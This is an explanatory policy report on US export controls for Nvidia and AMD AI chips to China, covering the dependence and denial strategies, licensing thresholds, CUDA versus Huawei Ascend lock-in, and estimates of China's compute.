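# Selling or Denying AI Chips to China: The Dependence and Denial Strategies

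## The chips, the rules and the two strategies

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that modern artificial intelligence uses. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. Americans disagree about what the restrictions are for. Some favor a dependence strategy, in which American companies sell China chips that are less powerful than their best so that Chinese developers keep building on American technology. Others favor a denial strategy, in which the United States withholds the chips on the grounds that any computing power it sells strengthens a rival. Policy has moved back and forth between the two. In 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, then allowed them again three months later. In January 2026 it opened the way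 for sales of the much stronger H200. By December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to write parts of the denial strategy into the annual defense bill.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying them by other numbers billions of times. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so an accelerator can do many thousands at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time. "Compute" is the usual word for the total computing power available for AI, measured by the number and performance of the chips.

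Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text or images through it and adjusting its parameters slightly after each batch. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips must exchange results after every step. Training therefore depends most on fast arithmetic and fast links between chips.

Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a question, and it places different demands on a chip than training does. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the parameters out of memory again. A model with 50 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 100 gigabytes. The H200 reads its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the infrastructure vendor Introl, so one pass over the parameters takes about 21 milliseconds.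 The arithmetic for one token, roughly two operations per parameter, takes about a tenth of a millisecond. With a single user, the chip therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, and it cannot produce more than about 48 tokens per second however fast it calculates. Operators get around much of this by serving many users in each pass, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, remains a common bottleneck. A chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory, such as the H20, can thus be poor for training but quite good for inference.

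CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and it includes large libraries of ready-made routines for AI operations. Most AI developers never write CUDA code themselves, but use higher-level tools that rely on it. CUDA runs only on Nvidia chips, so a team that moves to Ascend, the Chinese company Huawei's line of AI chips, has to replace CUDA and then test and tune its software again. CUDA is one layer of what people in the debate call the American technology stack, which runs from chips and software through data centers to models and applications.

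### How the rules measure a chip

American export rules express arithmetic speed as total processing performance (TPP). To find it, one takes the operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The multiplication puts different number formats on one scale, since a chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Introl puts the H200 at 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

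989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The same calculation for the MI325X, a chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, gives 1,300 × 16 = 20,800. Regulators can also add up TPP across a building. A November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies applies above a total of 12 million TPP, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. By Introl's figure, about 758 H200s would reach that threshold.

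TPP measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory, so a chip can score low on it and still be valuable for inference. The newer rules therefore add a measure of memory bandwidth. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, defines this measure. It counts all the gigabytes per second that pass between the processor and its memory chips, whether those sit in the same package or outside it, so a designer cannot lower the figure by moving memory out of the package. It excludes only traffic that already counts toward the chip's links to other devices.

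The first controls, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and judged chips by TPP, either alone or relative to silicon area, which put the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It cut the H20's arithmetic speed heavily but kept its memory fast, which the 2023 limits allowed. The H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, according to a forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*. That ratio presumably refers to arithmetic, and the gap for inference is smaller.

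### Licenses, and which chips can get one

An export license is the government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer abroad. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal, and the applicant has to overcome it. The lawyer Loveless writes in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* that in practice this meant most applications failed automatically. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies weigh each application on its record without presuming an answer, though they may still refuse it. BIS estimated that its switch to case-by-case review in January 2026 would bring in 100 more applications a year.

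The switch applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s), if the exporter meets conditions on American supply, security and testing.

| | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Status for China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 256 GB | 6,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
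| Ceiling in the January 2026 rule | 21,000 | No ceiling | 6,500 GB/s | Presumption of denial at or above either ceiling |

The chip figures come from Introl. The H200 is at about three quarters of each ceiling, while the MI325X is within one percent of the TPP limit. Nvidia's older H100 matches the H200 in computing performance but has less and slower memory, so it is also below both ceilings. The main data-center chips in Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceed the ceilings and remain subject to the presumption of denial. Chinese firms buy Ascend chips domestically, so American rules affect the chips' supply mainly through the factories and machines that produce them.

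The January rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, which leaves little room for another chip made just for China. Its easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to a Chinese company's data center abroad.

### The dependence strategy

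Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, gave the official version when the January rule came out. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release he said that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Both remarks give the conclusion of an argument. To reach it, one needs roughly four premises:

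1. China will buy. Chinese companies must want chips that are below the best, and the Chinese government must let them in.
2. Buyers stay locked in. Lock-in is a state in which leaving a supplier costs more than staying, even if a rival product is adequate. It has to last while Ascend improves.
3. Sales starve Huawei. An Nvidia chip sold in China must take the place of an Ascend order, so that Huawei earns less and fewer programmers write for its platform.
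4. The tie is worth more than the compute. Whatever the United States gains from the relationship, in revenue, influence or leverage, must outweigh what China does with the chips.

The harm depends on which premise is false. If China does not buy the chips, the dependence strategy achieves nothing, but the United States has not given away any compute. If China buys them and the lock-in turns out to be weak, the chips are in Chinese data centers and the United States has gained only the sales revenue.

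The first premise is also in some tension with the last. The strategy needs a chip strong enough to win over Huawei's customers but weak enough that the computing power it adds is harmless, and it is not obvious that such a chip exists.

### The denial strategy

Morrison Foerster describe the controls since October 2022 as part of an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI models, military and civilian. Supporters in Congress put it more bluntly. They want to "starve China of AI chips" and of the equipment to make them, in the words of a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Their argument is shorter:

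1. Compute decides AI capability. A country with much less of it will have weaker models or fewer copies of them at work, and clever engineering cannot make up the difference for long.
2. China cannot make enough. Its own chips must stay too few or too weak for its needs over the years that matter.
3. Sales fill the gap. American chips must add to China's total, and not simply replace chips it would otherwise have made.

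Denial also depends on keeping the withheld chips out of China's reach, a premise that usually goes unstated. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, and smugglers can bring chips in. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Huang himself acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a piece for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China to exploit. Their complaint about inconsistency is fair, and it also shows how much the strategy depends on enforcement, since under a poorly enforced ban the United States loses the sales without limiting China's computing power.

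The two arguments conflict most directly over Huawei. If Huawei can sell every Ascend chip it can make, an H200 sold to a Chinese company takes no order away from Huawei and adds to China's compute, as the denial strategy supposes. If Huawei could make more chips but lacks customers, the H200 displaces an Ascend chip, and Huawei loses both the income and the programmers who would have learned its platform. A good part of the dispute therefore depends on the factual question of whether supply or demand limits Huawei. The answer can change from year to year, and it can differ between kinds of chip if Huawei makes enough for inference but too few for large training runs.

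The dispute is also about timing. A chip's compute is useful immediately and loses value as better chips appear. Any benefits of dependence come later and grow with each year that Chinese developers keep using American chips. Someone who expects the next two or three years of AI development to be decisive will therefore lean toward denial, even if they accept that lock-in is real. American policy has mixed the two strategies, with case-by-case review for the H200 and a presumption of denial for Blackwell.

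### Timeline, April 2025 to December 2026

- April 2025: The Trump administration halts exports of the H20 to China.
- July 2025: The administration reverses itself and assures Nvidia that it can resume H20 shipments.
- Late 2025: Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbies to keep the Gain AI Act, an earlier attempt to restrict chip sales, out of the defense bill.
- December 8, 2025: President Trump announces that the United States will allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra.
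- January 15, 2026: The BIS rule takes effect, and the H200 moves to case-by-case review.
- July 14, 2026: Kessler tells a House committee that exports of the H200 to China have been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).
- August 2026: Beijing approves the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, as James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports.
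- Mid-November 2026: Huang resigns over an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Nvidia reinstates him 11 days later, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).
- November 17, 2026: Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, says the company no longer ships licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).
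- November 19, 2026: The BIS rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies takes effect.
- December 3, 2026: Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agrees to attach three export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. One of them would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

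## How CUDA is supposed to keep Chinese developers

The dependence strategy relies on Chinese developers finding it difficult to switch from CUDA to Huawei's Ascend chips. The difficulty varies greatly between layers of software, and switching is much harder for training a model than for running one.

### The layers of the lock-in

The deepest layer consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. A kernel cuts the data into pieces that fit in the chip's small internal memory and times the transfers to keep the arithmetic units busy. This depends on the hardware, so a kernel tuned for an Nvidia chip is of little use on an Ascend. According to *CANNBot-CAKE*, a Huawei report by Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), an Ascend operation takes two matching programs, one on the host computer that divides the data and one on the chip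 that schedules the calculations. New families of models also bring new variants of attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, and Gao, Pan and Su observe in *CANN Bench* (2026) that engineers have to fit these to Ascend each time.

Libraries sit above the kernels. Nvidia's cuDNN contains ready-made kernels for common neural-network operations, and NCCL moves data between chips that work on the same model. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). It has a driver, a runtime and libraries, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) compares this arrangement to Nvidia's. The arrangement is easier to copy than the nearly two decades of fixes and special cases in Nvidia's libraries.

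The lock-in is weakest in higher-level frameworks such as PyTorch. PyTorch code names an operation, and a lower layer finds the kernel for it. Huawei supplies an adapter, torch_npu, that sends these requests to its Ascend chips, and it also has its own framework, MindSpore. A program that uses only standard operations may need few changes. But large models often include custom CUDA kernels, added to make them faster, and these have to be rewritten. Software that translates CUDA code for other chips would avoid the rewriting, but Nvidia has blocked such efforts, according to TechRadar's *Brave or foolhardy?*.

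The value of debugging tools and trained engineers is harder to estimate. When a training run goes wrong, the cause may be the data, the model, a kernel or a faulty chip, and an engineer who knows Nvidia's tools and error messages finds it sooner. That knowledge took years to build, but engineers can also build it on a rival's chips. PC Gamer reported in 2025 that Nvidia's research chief blamed export controls for Chinese AI researchers' switch to writing software for Huawei. The magazine pointed out that the controls were costing Nvidia billions, which gave the company a reason to emphasize their harms.

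### What it takes to move a model

Inference uses only the forward pass, in which data runs through the model to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, and an optimizer, which makes those changes.

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei | Work to move inference | Further work to move training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | CUDA code | AscendC code | Kernels for the model's unusual operations | Kernels for the backward pass |
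| Libraries | cuDNN, NCCL | CANN libraries, including HCCL | Little, if the serving software supports them | A new communication plan for thousands of chips |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with torch_npu, or MindSpore | A plug-in for the serving software | New training scripts and optimizer settings |
| Debugging | Nvidia's profilers | Huawei's profilers | Checks of answers and speed | Checks of losses, gradients and optimizer states |

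For a popular model, others have already done most of the work needed to run inference on Huawei's Ascend chips. *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide from the widely used open-source serving engine vLLM, shows how to run a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on Ascend. The operator installs a prepared software image, downloads the model and starts a script. A compressed version of the model fits on one Huawei server.

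A port that works can still be far too slow. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, AMD's MI355X chip could run it at only one or two tokens per second for each user, according to measurements in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Within 26 days AMD's engineers had raised throughput on the same chip more than a hundredfold, almost entirely by replacing generic fallback code with tuned kernels. A chip can therefore lose most of its speed without tuned kernels, but a strong team can write them for a single model in about a month.

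Training is a larger job. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the post-training (further training of a finished model) of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910C chips. With an openly available recipe, the model's calculations used only 11.67 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity. Communication between chips took 52 percent of the time. Attention took about a quarter of the rest, and the chips' vector units were busy for less than a tenth of that period because they were waiting for scattered data. The team changed how it divided the model among the chips, overlapped communication with calculation and rewrote the slow kernels. These changes raised the share of peak capacity used to 34.22 percent. Without them, the team would have needed almost three times as many chips to train at the same speed.

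A training run can also produce wrong numbers without crashing. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes the problems China Telecom and Huawei had when they moved training to Ascend: numerical overflow, poor convergence, and losses (the measure of a model's error) that drifted away from those on the original hardware. The team looks for the cause by shrinking the job to a tiny model on one chip, then adding chips and parameters until the difference comes back. In one project with thousands of chips, the first loss matched on both platforms but the backward pass did not. The cause was a difference in how the two frameworks applied weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly to keep them from growing too large. An error of this kind is easy to fix before launch but can waste weeks of computing if the team misses it.

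### When leaving pays

The developer's choice can be put as an inequality. It leaves Nvidia when

S + L < p × C,

where S is the cost of switching, L is the value of the performance it loses on the new chips, p is the probability that it loses access to American chips, and C is what such a cutoff would cost if it had not switched. S and L partly trade off against each other, since a team that spends more on tuning loses less performance. All the numbers in the following example are invented. They describe a developer that plans half a year ahead.

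| Invented example | S | L | C | Leaves if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $10 million | $30 million | $300 million | 13% |
| Training | $80 million | $120 million | $400 million | 50% |

To estimate p, the developer has to judge the American government. Suppose it thinks the government is either steady, with a 5 percent chance of changing its chip policy in any half-year, or erratic, with a 40 percent chance. At first it gives a probability of 20 percent to "erratic". The chance of a change in the next half-year is then

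0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12,

or 12 percent, and the developer keeps everything on Nvidia.

In April 2025 the government halts sales of the H20. An erratic government was much more likely to do this, so by Bayes' rule the probability of "erratic" rises to 0.08 / 0.12, or 67 percent, and the chance of another policy change rises to 28 percent. In July the government allows sales again. Nvidia gets its market back, but this second policy change raises the probability of "erratic" to 94 percent and the chance of a further change to 38 percent. Since sales are now open, the next change would be another cutoff. The developer moves inference to Ascend, because 0.38 × $300 million is $114 million and the cost is only $40 million, but keeps training on Nvidia. Six months without another change would lower its estimate of the chance of a cutoff only to 37 percent.

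In this example, even a reversal in Nvidia's favor makes another cutoff look more likely, and developers lose trust faster than they regain it. This result assumes that the developer treats each change as evidence of what kind of government it faces. A developer that saw the July decision as a lasting settlement would lower its estimate of the risk, but the opening to the H200 in January 2026 and the current push in Congress to restrict sales make that view hard to defend. Tech Policy Press makes the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that AI infrastructure needs long-term planning and stable supply. Beijing can also cut off supply by restricting purchases, so p has to include the risk from both governments.

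A report about DeepSeek gives some evidence of what C looks like in practice. In June 2025, TechNode (2025) relayed a report by The Information that the H20 restrictions had delayed DeepSeek's next model, R2, and were also affecting use of its existing model, R1, which many customers ran on H20s.

The dependence strategy requires the left side of the inequality to stay large, and AI is now making it smaller. Public examples of AscendC code are scarce, so language models learned little of it. In published tests cited by Pan and colleagues, models given one attempt wrote a working kernel at most 2.1 percent of the time in AscendC, compared with 44 to 53 percent in CUDA. Pan and colleagues then built a system in which AI agents write a kernel, run it on the chip and repair it, using notes from earlier attempts. On 53 operations for the Ascend 950PR, the kernels passed all 1,060 standard test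 cases and 98 percent of 4,240 hidden ones. They were also a third faster than the baseline on average. These tests differ from the earlier ones, so the success rates are not directly comparable, and Huawei was testing its own tool. But if the result holds for the kernels of new models, AI is starting to make kernel writing, the scarcest skill in the move to Ascend, available to anyone.

### What developers have done since 2025

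DeepSeek is the best-documented case. After it released R1 in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged it to use Ascend, and it tried to train R2 on Huawei's chips. The attempt failed even with Huawei engineers on site, according to an August 2025 Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference. The Information explains R2's delay differently, but both explanations could be true, since a company short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Ascend. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

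Huawei was meanwhile trying to make switching easier. On August 5, 2025, it announced that it would open CANN by the end of the year. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu 2025), the Huawei executive Eric Xu said the company would open-source most of the software but would open only the interfaces of the compiler and the virtual instruction set. He said that Huawei intends to make its money from hardware, and admitted that customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek published its models. He also announced that the Ascend 950 chip adds SIMT, a programming style long used on Nvidia chips in which many threads can each handle a small, separate piece of data, and that it reads memory in blocks of 128 bytes instead of 512. Both changes should help with the scattered data access that left so much of the 910C idle in Shenzhen.

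DeepSeek also adapted its models to Chinese chips. In August 2025 it said that V3.1 used a number format designed for upcoming Chinese chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Before releasing V4, it let Chinese chipmakers test the model but withheld it from Nvidia and AMD, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Shan and colleagues found that only CUDA and CANN ran V4 well on the day of its release, whereas only CUDA had done so for V3 and R1 more than a year earlier. CUDA's support for V4 came largely from the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang, which suggests that a large developer community can make up for a model maker that favors a rival.

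On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. TileLang, a language for writing kernels at a higher level than CUDA or AscendC, may matter most for lock-in. With such a language, engineers can leave much of the hardware-specific detail to a compiler, though they still have to tune for each chip. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's platform by 2028, or even 2027.

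DeepSeek then announced on December 1 that Ascend 950DT chips were carrying large-scale user traffic for V4.1 Flash, and it published the code that serves the model. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists the company's operating figures. For inputs that average 98,440 tokens, the median wait for the first token is 277 milliseconds, and each user then receives 137.9 tokens per second. Caching does much to shorten the wait, since the system had already processed 97.2 percent of the input tokens and stored the results. Each card brings in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, though this is revenue, not profit. "Large-scale" also doesn't specify a share of traffic, so Nvidia chips may still carry most of it. Even so, by these figures the Ascend chips support a commercial service with good response times. Huawei has also nearly caught up with the H200, the best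 chip that China can license, on memory, which limits inference most. Xu's speech put the 950DT at 144 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, against 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second for the H200.

Training has moved more slowly. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in June 2026 that none of China's top models were known to have gone through pre-training, the first and most demanding stage, on Chinese chips. By then, China Telecom had trained three large models entirely on Ascend chips, according to Liu and colleagues. The largest had 1.1 trillion parameters and was trained on up to 8,192 chips. In November 2026 the company released Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, also trained entirely on Ascend, using 8,192 910C chips. It ranked third for coding and tied for third on agent tasks in that month's SuperCLUE, a Chinese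 benchmark, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). The team redesigned the model's architecture to suit the chip, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026).

Xing4.1-Preview is close to a counterexample to the claim that serious training needs Nvidia. But its developer, China Telecom, is state-owned and may accept drawbacks that a private developer would not. The evidence since 2025 is consistent with the view that switching away from Nvidia has become worthwhile for inference at DeepSeek and perhaps elsewhere, while Nvidia remains the better choice for frontier training.

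### Whether an Nvidia sale costs Huawei a customer

The dependence strategy also assumes that selling chips to China takes business from Huawei. Nvidia made this argument in a report to the US government, reviewed by The Wire China, warning that "Huawei production and sales will soar" if Washington kept Nvidia out of China. In May 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market and that Huawei had had a record year, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia says it has ‘largely conceded’ China’s AI chip market to Huawei*.

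A simple example illustrates the reply that Huawei already sells every chip it can make. Suppose China wants 100 chips and Huawei can make 60, counting all chips as equal in power. Huawei sells either all it can make or whatever demand Nvidia leaves unmet, whichever is smaller. If Nvidia sells 30 chips, there is still demand for 70 more, so Huawei loses no sales and China gets 90 chips instead of 60. If Nvidia sells 50, Huawei also sells 50, so Nvidia displaces 10 chips and adds 40 to China's total. Displacement becomes the main effect only when demand is close to what Huawei can make. If China wanted only 70 chips, Nvidia's 30 would displace 20 and add 10.

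Most of the recent evidence points to a shortage of chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued in December 2025 that export controls hold back Huawei's production and that the company is falling further behind Nvidia. SemiAnalysis expected a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the processor, to become Huawei's bottleneck. When DeepSeek released V4, it warned that throughput would be limited until Ascend 950 chips arrived in the second half of 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. Shan and Patel wrote in October that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, reported for the state-run Global Times that in December the founder of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, called limited computing power the biggest constraint on its new M4 model.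 When chips are this scarce, Huawei can have a record year just by making more of them, whether or not Nvidia is in the market.

Nvidia's sales in China can hurt Huawei even if Huawei still sells every chip it makes, because it may have to charge less when buyers have an alternative. In 2024 the two companies were competing on price. Nvidia cut the price of the H20, which was in abundant supply and slightly slower than Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*. Nvidia's sales also occupy scarce engineers, since a team tuning kernels for the H200 is not improving Huawei's CANN at the same time. These effects may not slow Huawei much. Lower prices leave it less to invest, but the Chinese government supports it as a national champion, and its shortages of memory and manufacturing equipment are not mainly caused by a lack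 of money.

The argument for displacement is stronger over a longer period. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a country denied American chips will develop its own more effectively. If Huawei's suppliers overcome their bottlenecks, M catches up with D and every Nvidia chip sold begins to take an order from Huawei. Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei most at that point, which is also when Chinese buyers would need Nvidia least.

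### Chips already in China

Nvidia no longer ships chips of the H200's generation to China, so for now any lock-in has to work through the many chips that Chinese companies already own. The Information reported that DeepSeek alone had used 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including 30,000 H20s, to train R1. These chips keep running after a cutoff, and so does the CUDA code written for them. A large stock also lowers C in the inequality, because a cutoff then stops a company's growth but not its current work. Companies with many Nvidia chips can therefore wait longer before they switch, especially for training.

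But the stock wears out, and it becomes a smaller share of the total as companies buy other chips. ChinaTalk's *Does NVIDIA Have a Future in China?* described in 2024 how Nvidia could no longer replace failed chips with the same model after the earlier bans, so Chinese owners looked for second-hand A800s and H800s. In another invented case, a company starts with 100,000 Nvidia chips, loses a tenth of the remaining ones each year, and buys 40,000 Ascends a year. After three years it still has about 73,000 Nvidia chips, but they are only 38 percent of its total. Most of its new kernels, and most of what its new engineers learn, will probably be for Ascend.

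Old chips are also less suited to new models. Most of the setups that SemiAnalysis tested on V4's release day used the model's native number format, which includes 4-bit numbers, but the H200 setups did not.

As developers move to Huawei, the work of switching back begins to keep them there. China Telecom trained its models in MindSpore, so to return to Nvidia it would have to change its framework as well as its kernels, then check again for numerical faults. It would have little reason to do that work for chips whose supply either government could stop again.

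## How much strength the sold chips add

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the American lead rests on computing power alone. If he is right, the harm in selling chips to China, and therefore the case for denying them, depends on how much computing power they add to what China can make, smuggle or rent. The number of chips matters as much as their quality. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote that the main question is whether the United States sells a few hundred thousand chips of the H200's class or several million.

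### A worked example: 600,000 H200s

In early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for import approval from Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At a TPP of 15,832 each, the stockpile holds

600,000 × 15,832 = 9,499,200,000,

or about 9.5 billion TPP. Analysts usually convert such totals into H100 equivalents, which compare a chip's peak arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Since the H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic, the stockpile is worth 600,000 H100 equivalents. For work that depends on memory bandwidth it is worth more, about 840,000 H100s, because the H200's memory is some 40 percent faster, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank analysis that came out just before Trump approved the sales.

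Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined arithmetic of 880,000 H100s. Since

600,000 / 880,000 = 0.68,

the stockpile equals about eight months of Huawei's production. The result is similar for memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's breakdown by type of chip implies about 3.9 million terabytes per second for the whole year's Ascends, and the stockpile has 2.9 million, or nine months' worth.

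Other estimates of output put the stockpile at between about six months and a year and a half of production. McGuire's median forecast for 2026, made in December 2025, was one million Ascends, half of them 910Cs and half the newer 950s. That is roughly 630,000 H100 equivalents, so the stockpile would equal more than eleven months of output. His high forecast was twice as large, which would reduce that to just under six months. According to Introl, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, used a lower figure of about 390,000 H200 equivalents from all Chinese factories in 2026. At that rate, the stockpile would equal a year and a half of output.

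All these calculations use the chips' rated performance, which probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C to perform only 60 percent as well as an H100, although it has about 80 percent of the H100's TPP. If every Ascend fell short of its rated performance by the same proportion, Huawei's output for 2026 would shrink to 660,000 H100 equivalents, and the stockpile would equal eleven months of that output.

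### What China already has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Legally imported chips account for about 460,000, smuggled chips for 452,000 and chips from Chinese companies for 904,000. Chinese companies rent the remaining 1.03 million or so in data centers abroad.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion article by Corvino, started from what China's AI models need and also reached 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the article reaches that figure by assuming that the whole fleet is busy 20 percent of the time. The same calculation gives a minimum of 558,000, and would give 1.4 million if the fleet were busy 40 percent of the time.

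Some chips from Chinese companies are made outside China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, deceived by a proxy company, produced about three million processor dies for Huawei, enough for roughly a million H100 equivalents. This enforcement failure gave Huawei more potential computing power than the Hong Kong stockpile holds, though Huawei still had to find memory for the dies.

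Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, a higher figure than ChinaTalk's. It uses two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch reduced this number to account for allegations that may be false, then scaled it up on the guess that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. The estimate depends heavily on the guess about detection, which nobody can check.

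The table compares the Hong Kong stockpile with these amounts. It includes OpenAI's capacity, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* derives from the electric power of the company's data centers.

| | H100 equivalents | 600,000 H200s as a share |
|---|---|---|
| China's legal imports before the H200 | 460,000 | 130% |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | 91% (38% to 207%) |
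| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 68% |
| Rented abroad by Chinese companies | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | 58% (33% to 100%) |
| OpenAI's capacity | 1.7 million | 35% |
| All compute available to China | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | 21% (13% to 33%) |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | 2.6% |

### Arithmetic for training, memory for inference

H100 equivalents measure a chip's strength in training better than its strength in inference, and the H20 is much weaker in training than in inference. According to the Institute for Progress, the H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H200 performs 1,979 trillion, so the H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed. A training job that fully uses 10,000 H200s would need about 67,000 H20s to run at the same speed, and in practice more, because chips lose more time exchanging results as their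 number grows.

For inference, however, arithmetic speed matters little when a chip serves a single user. In the earlier example of a model with 50 billion parameters, an H200 needed about 21 milliseconds per token, nearly all of it to read memory. The arithmetic would take about 0.7 milliseconds on an H20, compared with 0.1 on the H200. If the H20's memory were as fast as the H200's, the user would not notice the difference.

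The H20's weakness appears when the operator serves many users at once, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them but does the arithmetic separately for each. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 30 users on the H20 and about 200 on the H200. Real systems also have to read stored data for each conversation, so memory remains the bottleneck up to a higher number of users, which favors the H20. The H20 is also slow to take in a long document, though it writes the answer quickly. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, in a stage called prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads.

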